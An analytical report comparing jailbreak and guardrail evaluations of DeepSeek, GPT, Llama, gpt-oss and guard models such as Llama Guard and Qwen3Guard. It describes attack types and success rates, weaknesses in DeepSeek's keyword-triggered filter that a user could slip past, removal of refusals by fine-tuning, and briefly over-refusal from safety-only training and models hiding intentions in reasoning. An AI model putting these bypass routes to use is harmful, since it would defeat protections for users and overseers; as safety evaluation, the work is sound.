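| Attack | DeepSeek distilled | GPT-3.5 Turbo (two versions) | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34–42% | 22% and 34% | 21% | 10% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 31–42% | 25% and 3% | 12% | 3% |
| Harmful words drawn in text characters | 27–45% | 33% and 37% | 23% | 22% |
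| Persuasion | 16–21% | 15% and 11% | 17% | 12% |
| Automated search, transferred | 37–53% | 63% and 48% | 56% | 58% |

The distilled models complied with about two in five direct requests. Hand-written jailbreaks barely raised that rate, and persuasion roughly halved it. GPT-4 Turbo resisted direct requests and hand-written jailbreaks much better, but the transferred search succeeded against it 58% of the time, more often than against any of the DeepSeek models. A tester who used only that attack would have concluded that GPT-4 Turbo had the weaker guardrails. The attack is a version of Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method from the researchers who later tested R1 for Cisco.

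The GPT-4 models also did worse on copyright. The June version reproduced protected text in 11% of cases and Turbo in 4%, compared with about 1% for the smallest DeepSeek model and none for the other DeepSeek models. HarmBench counts a copyright violation only if the model reproduces the actual text, which a small model may not have memorized, so the lower rates don't necessarily reflect better training.

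Wu and colleagues conclude that larger DeepSeek models are easier to jailbreak, but the evidence depends on the attack. Direct requests succeeded 41% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 40% at 32 billion. An attack that uses the model's weights to calculate a string of characters that defeats refusal succeeded 33% of the time on the smallest model and 55% on the largest. Attackers can use this method directly on an open-weight model but not on a closed one.

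Some of the study's figures look unreliable. Both GPT-4 models have identical rates for two different attacks, and two columns of DeepSeek results are identical. The table includes none of these figures. Wu and colleagues also state that every DeepSeek model blocked all the chemical and biological jailbreaks, but elsewhere they describe one of the models producing a detailed plan for chemical synthesis.

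Even if its figures are sound, the study could not rank R1 or separate the effect of a model's country from the effect of its open weights, because it did not test the full R1 and included no American open-weight model except the Llama underlying one of the distilled versions. It does add independent evidence that models with the DeepSeek name had weak guardrails in English. Wu and colleagues also cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which R1 did worse than OpenAI's o3-mini on standard safety benchmarks. R1's written reasoning also contained more harmful content than its final answers. Users can see that reasoning, so grading only the final answers would miss some of the harmful content they see.

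### R1 in Chinese

English-language attacks reveal little about the risks that Chinese regulators care about most. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested the full R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek developed R1 from. The researchers work for the telecommunications company China Unicom, and their benchmark follows the five groups of risks in the TC260 standard. One part uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model recognises risky content, and the other tests whether it refuses questions involving discrimination and violations of "socialist core values".

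The table compares the two DeepSeek models with three of the other Chinese models in the study.

| Model | Risks recognised | Questions refused | Refused, discrimination | Refused, values | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 68% | 32% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 60% | 24% | 86% | 0.4% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 87% | 78% | 60% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 91% | 74% | 53% | 89% | 0.2% |
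| Yi-34B | 69% | 70% | 44% | 89% | 0.6% |

R1 refused 94% of the questions about values, the highest share of any model in the study, but only 32% of those about discrimination. Only V3 refused fewer of the discrimination questions. R1's refusal training had worked much better on political subjects than on discrimination, at least in Chinese.

The highest refusal rate in the study was 78%, by Qwen1.5-32B, well below the 95% that TC260 requires. Services built on these models may still have met the requirement, since providers write their own test questions.

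R1's harm rate of 0% does not necessarily contradict Cisco's 100%, because the tests differed in almost every respect. Zhang and colleagues asked about politics and discrimination rather than malware or weapons, and they did not use an automated attack to look for jailbreaks. They also did not count every failure to refuse as harmful, so R1 could answer about a third of the questions and still score 0%. That score is still questionable, because in one of the paper's own examples R1 suggests ways to bring about age discrimination.

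R1's low score on the multiple-choice questions may partly reflect a failure to follow the format. It recognised only 65% of the violations of values, the lowest score in the study, although it refused such questions more often than any other model. In one example, R1 was asked about a disputed reef in the South China Sea and set out the Chinese government's position instead of choosing an option. Zhang and colleagues call this a safe response, but R1 would have lost the point if the scoring required a letter.

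All the comparison models were Chinese, and most were older and much smaller than R1. The study shows that R1 lagged behind several Qwen models in refusing questions in Chinese, but it did not compare R1 with Llama or GPT.

### Commercial interests and headlines

All three companies that published on January 31 sold protection against the problem they reported. Robust Intelligence had developed what Cisco calls the industry's first AI firewall, and in its post about R1, Cisco urged businesses to use third-party guardrails. Enkrypt AI recommended guardrails and continuous monitoring, both of which it offers. Bachwani recommended real-time filters in a post that ended with an offer of a 30-day trial of the Qualys product.

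Companies that sell guardrails benefit when any popular model looks unsafe. That is a good reason to distrust loose definitions of failure, as Enkrypt AI's examples show, but a weaker reason to suspect bias against Chinese models. Cisco's scores made Llama and GPT-4o look nearly as unsafe as R1. The academic studies, which did not promote guardrail products, also found weak refusals in DeepSeek models, but none tested whether R1's refusals were weaker than an American open-weight model's.

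The complaint about headlines is better founded. In *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*, Tangermann reported Llama's 96% and wrote that Llama had "flunked almost as badly", but only near the end. Dyos compared R1 only with o1-preview, at 26%, and did not mention Llama. Techzine was an exception. It said in its headline that the problem had nothing to do with China, and in the article it named Llama as the only model close to R1.

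Cisco encouraged the narrower reading. Its text compared R1 with o1 and gave Llama's score only in the charts, where readers noticed it and objected in the comments. The text also said that other leading models had shown "at least partial resistance", although Llama had blocked only two of 50 requests.

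## Refusal in the weights and filters in the service: DeepSeek's own figures and separate guard models

A safety report appended to a later version of DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1's weights alone with the same weights behind the filter from DeepSeek's official service. Under jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the filter and 4.3% with it. None of the outside tests of early 2025 compared R1 with and without a service filter.

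### How DeepSeek's filter works

DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system. After each round of conversation, the system checks the user's message against a list of keywords that are common in unsafe or ethically sensitive conversations. If a keyword matches, it sends the message and R1's answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with written review instructions. V3 lists which of 11 safety standards the answer breaks, or returns −1 if it breaks none. Whether the system retracts the answer depends on this result.

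The standards cover familiar dangers such as advice on crime, self-harm and weapons. They also require answers to comply with local laws and forbid predictions that might cause panic, help with getting around network restrictions, and false promises such as offering to send an email. Under the first standard, V3 must look for signs of a jailbreak and count harmful content as a violation even if it comes with a disclaimer.

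Checking keywords first saves money because V3 reviews only the flagged conversations. However, the keyword search covers the user's message but not R1's answer, so if the message contains none of the listed words, V3 never reviews the conversation, however harmful the answer. The review also happens after R1 has answered, so if the service displays text as R1 generates it, a user could copy the answer before the system retracts it.

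### R1 with and without the filter

For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o classified each answer as unsafe if it broke the standards, safe if it dealt with the question and warned of the risks, or a rejection if it was a bare refusal or the filter blocked it. DeepSeek then repeated the test with the questions inserted at random into 2,232 jailbreak templates.

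The table gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe or rejected. The remainder were safe.

| Model | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, plain | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, weights alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, weights alone | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 46.5 |
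| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |

The paper's text swaps two of these figures, giving rejection rates under jailbreaks of 79.8% for R1 and 87.3% for o1. The table is almost certainly right, because it also lists each model's increase from plain questions, and those increases (60.0 points for R1 with the filter, 29.4 for o1) fit only the figures shown here.

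DeepSeek used a safety reward model in training R1, but without the filter, a fixed set of jailbreak templates still drew unsafe answers from the model 86% of the time. Cisco's 100% success rate with an attack that searched for better wordings is therefore not surprising. The filter cut unsafe answers by 66% on plain questions and by 95% under jailbreaks. It also blocked some acceptable answers, lowering the share of safe answers to plain questions from 69% to 64%. All the questions were on risky subjects, so the test does not show how often the filter would block an ordinary request.

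Other Chinese models resisted jailbreaks better than R1. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbreaks, about the same as GPT-4o and slightly more than Claude. R1's rate was nearly three times as high as Qwen's and more than twice as high as V3's, although R1 and V3 started from the same base model. Filters may have lowered the closed models' rates, because DeepSeek's results for other companies include any filters those companies applied. DeepSeek tested no American open-weight model, so its figures don't show how R1 compared with Llama.

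The 4.3% success rate is for attackers who do not adapt to the filter. DeepSeek used the same kind of template with and without the filter and reports no attempt to word requests to avoid the keyword list.

The filter appears to matter less on public benchmarks, where R1's average safety score across six of them was 95.0% with the filter and 85.9% without. HarmBench accounts for the whole difference. It is the only one of the six for which DeepSeek gives separate scores with and without the filter, and R1 scored 89.3% with it and 35.0% without. Qwen2.5-72B scored 83.0% on HarmBench and GPT-4o scored 72.7%.

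DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score to copyright, because R1 reproduced song lyrics on request. But copyright requests make up only a quarter of HarmBench's text behaviours, so they could account for at most 25 of the 65 points R1 lost. R1's visible reasoning also lowered its score. Without the filter, the score rose from 35.0% to 58.0% when the grader saw only the final answer.

DeepSeek also translated its own questions into 50 languages. The filter raised R1's score from 74.2% to 85.9%, close to Claude's 88.3%. But a safe answer earned five points and a rejection four, so a system that rejected every question would have scored 80%.

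DeepSeek advises anyone who offers a service based on R1 to build a similar system, with safety standards adapted to that service. DeepSeek published the review instructions in full but only described the keyword list, so hosts would have to write their own. They would also have to run V3, which is as large as R1, or use a cheaper model for the review.

### Why the two layers cannot simply be multiplied

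Suppose a model's weights comply with 86% of attacks and a filter catches 80% of the harmful answers. If the filter is equally likely to catch a harmful answer whichever attack produced it, the share of attacks that get through is

0.86 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.172, or about 17%.

In practice, the same disguise can get past both layers. In a hypothetical set of attacks, half are familiar role plays and half hide the request in a code. The model complies with 72% of the role plays and 100% of the coded requests, which still averages 86%. The filter catches 95% of the harmful answers to role plays and 65% of those to coded requests, which still averages 80%. Overall, 19% of attacks get through, only slightly more than before. But an attacker who notices the difference and sends only coded requests will succeed 35% of the time, twice the rate given by the simple calculation.

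DeepSeek's layers were also not independent, but this helped the defender because the filter removed a larger share of unsafe answers under jailbreaks than on plain questions. If it had removed only 66% under jailbreaks, as it did on plain questions, 29% of the attacks would have succeeded instead of 4.3%. Jailbreak templates probably contain more suspicious wording than plain questions, which would trigger the keyword list more often, and the review instructions specifically warn V3 about manipulation. DeepSeek did not test either explanation.

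A filter's catch rate on one set of harmful answers is a poor guide to its catch rate on another. The only reliable way to measure how well a model's refusals and a filter work together is to test attacks against the combined system.

### Guard models with fixed categories

Instead of a second large model, a host can use a smaller guard model. The table describes four that anyone can download.

| Guard model | Parameters | What it reads | What it returns |
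|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, US) | 12 billion | Requests and answers, including images | Safe or unsafe, with the categories violated |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, China) | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Requests and answers in text | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, US) | 20 or 120 billion | Text and the operator's written policy | Its reasoning and a label |
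| Shieldstral (Mistral, France) | 3 billion | Text or images and a yes/no question | A score from 0 to 1 |

Developers usually report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful items the model flags) with precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Meta introduced the first of these guard models in *Llama Guard* (2023). The model takes a conversation and a list of hazard categories and outputs either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by category codes, according to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists 14 categories, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, elections and the abuse of code-running tools. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, version 4 can run on a single GPU.

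Llama Guard 4 makes many errors even when nobody is trying to fool it. In Meta's tests on English answers, it caught 69% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. Its F1 was 61%, which implies a precision of about 55%, so nearly half the answers it flagged were harmless. In other languages, it caught only 43% of harmful answers.

Alibaba's guard model can also mark content as "controversial", for cases where reasonable policies differ. An operator can treat such content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* that they found these cases by splitting their 1.19 million training examples in half and training a strict and a lenient classifier on each half. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the researchers marked an example as controversial when the two classifiers disagreed.

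Zhao and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard has an average F1 of 90.0 on English requests, compared with 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. But they used whichever mode did better on each benchmark, which an operator could not do without knowing the correct labels in advance. Either mode alone would average about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an older guard model based on Qwen. Qwen3Guard's lead is more convincing on English answers, where strict mode alone averages 83.6 and the best older model averages 79.9.

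Qwen3Guard's largest lead over Llama Guard 4 was on Alibaba's own test of politically sensitive requests in Chinese, where it scored 88.6 in strict mode and Llama Guard 4 scored 18.9. This gap comes mostly from the models' different policies. Qwen3Guard has a category for false information about governments, historical events and public figures, while the closest Llama Guard categories are defamation and elections. On the other two sets of Chinese requests, Qwen3Guard averaged 78 and Llama Guard 4 averaged 57.

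One version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks an answer while the main model is writing it. It classifies every token (a word or piece of a word) and raises an alarm when two in a row look unsafe or controversial. In about 86% of 813 test answers, the first alarm came in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. Stream had more trouble with reasoning text, catching the problem within 128 tokens only about two-thirds of the time. It scores about two points lower than the version that reads complete answers, but it can stop a harmful answer partway through, which DeepSeek's after-the-fact review cannot do.

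### Guard models that read a policy

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard learn their categories in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a policy the operator has written, reasons about whether the content violates it, and gives a label. The operator can read the reasoning to see why the model flagged something, though OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented claims about the policy.

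In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the hardest test gave the models several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if every label was right. The larger model got 46.3% right and the smaller one 43.6%, about the same as OpenAI's much bigger GPT-5 (43.2%). On an older public moderation test, both safeguard models had an F1 of 82.9%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

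Mistral's Shieldstral also accepts a policy in ordinary language but does not write out any reasoning. Its input has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, one yes/no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the content itself. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, calculate the score from the model's raw preference for "yes" and "no" as the next word:

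s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes exceeds z_no by 2, the score is 0.88. The standard threshold is 0.5, and an operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise it.

Much of Shieldstral's training data pairs the same text with different questions. For instance, a threat of arson appears with a question about violence, where the correct answer is "yes", and with a question about a related category, where it is "no". This trains the model to apply the policy it is given instead of flagging everything unpleasant. Its average F1 across text benchmarks was 84.9%, the same as that of OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. On a test of unfamiliar policies, it scored 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for OpenAI's model.

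### Attacks on guard models

These accuracy figures come mainly from fixed benchmarks rather than attacks designed to get past a particular guard. Zhao and colleagues warn that paraphrasing or obfuscation may defeat Qwen3Guard. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard with jailbreaks, but it used the model as a chatbot, which is not its intended purpose, so the test measures whether the model gives harmful answers, not whether it mislabels disguised content. Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral partly on jailbreaks but report no separate attack on the finished classifier.

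*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Most came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. Young wrote the other 145, many of which present a harmful aim as business or research. The table shows five of the models.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
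|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 82.0% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 78.0% | 91.8% | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 77.1% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 32.2% | 95.9% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 21.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% | 24.8% |

Qwen3Guard, the Chinese guard, was the most accurate on public prompts but fell behind two of the American ones on new prompts. Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts or similar ones, but cannot prove it. Whether the new prompts are harmful is also more debatable. One of the paper's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard would arguably be right to allow it. The 33.8% is therefore good evidence that benchmark scores overstate protection, but an unreliable estimate of how much real harm would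 get past Qwen3Guard.

Llama Guard 3's results vary widely with the choice of prompts. Zhao and colleagues reported an F1 of 99.0 on HarmBench's requests, but the model caught barely a fifth of Young's harmful prompts, many of which were jailbreaks.

Guards also tend to fail on the same prompts. In Young's test, 291 prompts defeated at least seven of the ten guards. If the guards failed independently, their error rates on harmful prompts would predict only about 140 such prompts. Adding a second guard therefore gives less protection than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

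Two guard models, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety and an older version of IBM's Granite Guardian, sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. Young's software detected this in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, respectively. A service that showed users the guard's output could give them harmful content.

### Filters compared with trained refusal

Alibaba tried both approaches on a small model, Qwen3-4B. In the first experiment, Qwen3Guard-Stream monitored the answers, and whenever it flagged something, the system deleted the latest stretch of text and had the model regenerate it. In the second, Alibaba used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as a reward in further training, along with a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, and tested the model without a filter. The tests included 2,000 harmful prompts, and a larger Qwen model judged the answers.

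| Qwen3-4B | Safe answers, reasoning off | Safe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.5% | 43.8% |
| With streaming filter | 85.7% | 72.0% |
| After safety training | 86.5% | 83.4% |

Training worked as well as the filter when the model answered directly, and better when it reasoned first. Training had an advantage because its prompts came from the same collection of jailbreaks as the test prompts. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can use a guard model to train much of the guard's protection into the main model's weights.

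Training can also cause severe over-refusal. When Alibaba rewarded only safety in training, 99.7% of the model's answers were safe, but it refused 96.6% of requests. Filters have a similar problem because harmful messages are rare in ordinary use. If one answer in 100 were harmful, a guard with Llama Guard 4's English error rates would correctly flag 0.69 answers per 100 and wrongly flag 10.9, so about 94% of the flagged answers would be harmless. An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the filter's threshold or choosing a looser mode, but changing how readily the model itself refuses usually takes more training.

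Filters are much easier to repair than released weights. A host that discovers a new jailbreak can add a keyword or rewrite a policy, and the change protects every user of the service at once. Retraining a guard with fixed categories takes longer, but the host can still replace it without changing the main model. Once flawed weights are released, nobody can recall the old copies, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes.

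The developer pays for trained refusal mostly before release, while the host pays for filters every time they run. OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning in some launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. To save computing power, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose what its reasoning model checks, much as DeepSeek uses keywords. Shieldstral is cheaper because it needs only one output token per question, and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) states that it runs on a single 16GB GPU.

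Whoever runs the model decides whether to use a filter. Mistral does not offer Shieldstral as a hosted service, so its *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains how operators can run it themselves. A company with customers to protect has good reason to run a filter, but someone who downloads R1 to write malware does not. The 85.9% figure from DeepSeek's tests applies to that person, while the 4.3% figure applies only to the official service or to a host with an equally good filter. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without added filters in September 2025, so its results describe the weights.

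## American open-weight releases from August 2025: gpt-oss, Llama, Gemma and others

Cisco's test of R1 included only one American open-weight model, Llama 3.1. OpenAI released two newer ones, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. Both are text-only reasoning models, which OpenAI later adapted into the gpt-oss-safeguard guard models. The larger one has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80GB GPU. The smaller one needs as little as 16GB of memory, so many more people can run it than can run R1.

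OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that businesses may need their own safeguards to match the protection of the company's hosted services.

### What OpenAI trained into gpt-oss

OpenAI first filtered the training data, reusing its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, especially hazardous biology. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 paper by its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues.

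Cutting biology data from gpt-oss's training seems to have made little difference. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini has similar general ability but did not have its biology data cut in this way. When Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests. The researchers suggest that attackers may also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text, though they say they did not test this.

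OpenAI used deliberative alignment for refusal training, which teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. It did not train the reasoning text to look acceptable, because earlier research had found that models trained this way can learn to hide their intentions. The reasoning may therefore contain material that breaks OpenAI's policies, a weakness similar to one in R1's visible reasoning. OpenAI tells developers not to show users the unfiltered reasoning.

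OpenAI also trained the models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks messages by source. The system message comes first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own messages and tool output. OpenAI collected examples of conflicting messages and trained the models to obey the higher-ranked one. A company that hosts gpt-oss can then set rules that its users should not be able to override. The hierarchy does not protect against someone who runs the model themselves and wants harmful answers, because that person writes the system message.

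The gpt-oss models followed the hierarchy less reliably than o4-mini. In one test, the system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user tried to get the phrase anyway. The larger gpt-oss model passed 78% of the time, the smaller one 64% and o4-mini 92%. OpenAI acknowledges that this may make it harder for developers to block jailbreaks with a system message, but points out that they can fine-tune the models to resist the attacks they encounter.

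In all six of OpenAI's hierarchy tests, a user's message conflicts with a system or developer message. None of the tests included instructions planted in a web page or file, so the scores do not measure resistance to agent hijacking.

### Refusal scores

OpenAI used language models to judge whether answers were unsafe under its policies. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, calculated by subtracting OpenAI's published scores from 100%.

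| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime, standard requests | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Non-violent crime, known jailbreaks | 2.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Non-violent crime, realistic conversations | 30.8 | 34.4 | 34.2 | 42.7 |
| Violent crime, realistic conversations | 18.3 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 36.7 |
| Self-harm instructions, realistic conversations | 9.0 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 26.5 |
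| Threatening harassment, realistic conversations | 16.8 | 18.1 | 30.5 | 25.5 |

The standard requests are now too easy to distinguish between OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI designed the realistic conversations to be harder, and they are longer and less straightforward. On non-violent crime, the larger gpt-oss model gave unsafe answers about 15 times as often in these conversations as it did in response to the jailbreaks. The jailbreak score alone therefore makes the model look much safer than it is in long conversations.

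OpenAI calls its jailbreak test StrongReject, but its scores are not comparable with those from Souly and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. OpenAI inserted requests from its own tests into known jailbreaks and used its own graders, which classify answers only as safe or unsafe. It does not list the jailbreaks or state how many attempts it allowed.

R1's weights gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own test, compared with about 2% for gpt-oss-120b in OpenAI's. The tests used different prompts and graders, so the figures can't be used to measure how much stronger gpt-oss is, but the gap is large enough to suggest that its refusal training works better against familiar jailbreaks.

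OpenAI gives no sample sizes for these tests, so small gaps such as the one between 18.3% and 15.5% may be due to chance. It also reports no score for over-refusal.

### The worst-case study

All these scores are for the models as OpenAI released them. Wallace and colleagues point out that the 2024 papers on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 also judged potential harm by how often the released model refused, although a determined attacker would alter the weights first. They therefore altered gpt-oss's weights themselves, as an attacker would, before releasing it.

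The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They gave a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b further reinforcement learning with OpenAI's own training system. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, another to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and specialist material, and a third to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity, using hacking challenges. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

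The refusals were easy to remove, at least for OpenAI. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to almost zero, and the model could still do as well on a general science benchmark. The strong jailbreak scores therefore offer no protection against an attacker who can also remove the refusals.

The attacker's gain depended on the subject. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it always refused, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. But the altered model did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 on one biology test and lower on the others.

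OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below the threshold, both in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity.

Cybersecurity training had much less effect. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Removing refusals made no difference because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges.

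### The comparison with Chinese models

To see whether gpt-oss would give attackers much they could not already download, OpenAI also compared the altered model with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

| Biology test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
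| Questions on creating biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Clearly better than the Chinese models |
| Four outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About 3–5 points better than R1-0528 |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance it. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

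OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models, and in its own tests it gave them no web browsing, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. Its conclusion about added risk is more convincing as a result, because gpt-oss had most of the advantages in the comparison and still gained only a small lead. But the comparison cannot show which country's models would be more dangerous if they were all fine-tuned and tested the same way.

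It also provides little evidence about which models had stronger refusals. The Chinese models refused some of the questions on biological threats, and OpenAI used jailbreaks to get answers from them. The researchers do not report trying those jailbreaks on the released gpt-oss, whose score of zero came from ordinary requests.

The timing of Chinese releases made it easier for OpenAI to argue that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the altered model.

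If every developer reasons this way, the total risk can rise without anyone taking a large step. If ten successive releases each scored three points above the best model already available, the last would be 30 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### Criticism from outside reviewers

OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They saw an early draft and unpublished details, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

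Some of these changes affected the experiment itself. OpenAI added training data on finding errors in procedures, along with a test on unpublished procedures that the models could not have seen online. It also began to report refusals separately from other failures. Otherwise, a model that refuses to answer looks the same as one that does not know the answer.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. One was to have the model generate several attempts in every test and choose the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain. Another was to drop the test on published laboratory procedures from OpenAI's risk thresholds because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap.

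The third concerned attackers who combine models. Someone could use a stronger closed model for most of a project and turn to gpt-oss only when the closed model refused. Reviewers wanted OpenAI to count closed models' refusals as failures and measure how much an open model could make up for them. OpenAI replied that the calculation would reveal little, since most of its test questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks and closed models therefore answered nearly all of them. That is a fair answer about the calculation, but it also means the tests cannot show how much an attacker gains from a model that never refuses.

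Wallace and colleagues give other reasons they may have underestimated the danger. Their training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their agents used simple tools. The reassuring cybersecurity result also reflects the limited agent skills of a 2025 model. They warn that if progress continues at the same pace, even small open models might reach the High threshold.

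### Meta, Amazon and other developers in 2026

American open-weight models improved sharply in October 2026. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) credits the improvement to Meta's Muse Spark Open and to Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection. Without these two, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety post-training because it was releasing the weights, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The company reports "strong safeguards" in the risk categories it measured and says the model met the release thresholds in its framework for the most severe risks. The announcement contains no refusal or jailbreak scores, but Meta refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation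 report. Meta also does not say in the announcement whether it tried to remove the model's refusals, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

That omission matters more for this model than it would have for a weaker one. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, but it can run on two Apple desktop computers, so users can avoid any host that would filter their requests. Meta also encourages developers to train the model further for their own purposes. But it kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

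On December 1, 2026, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model for software development and office work. Amazon (2026) compared it with other models on 12 benchmarks covering coding, science, machine learning and professional tasks. None of these benchmarks tests refusals or resistance to jailbreaks, so Ergo's high rank among American open-weight models isn't evidence of how strong or weak its guardrails are.

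Ergo is nevertheless capable enough for its guardrails to matter. It scored 65.4% on Amazon's own unpublished software tasks, compared with 55.3% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5, 28.1% for Muse Spark Open and 4.1% for Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from NVIDIA. Even if Ergo and Nemotron refused equally often, an attacker who needed working code would probably get far more help from Ergo when it failed to refuse.

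### One American baseline or several

American open-weight models vary in how well they are protected. Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, while gpt-oss seems to resist at least the well-known jailbreaks, according to OpenAI's figures. A Chinese model could therefore match one American model and look much weaker than another.

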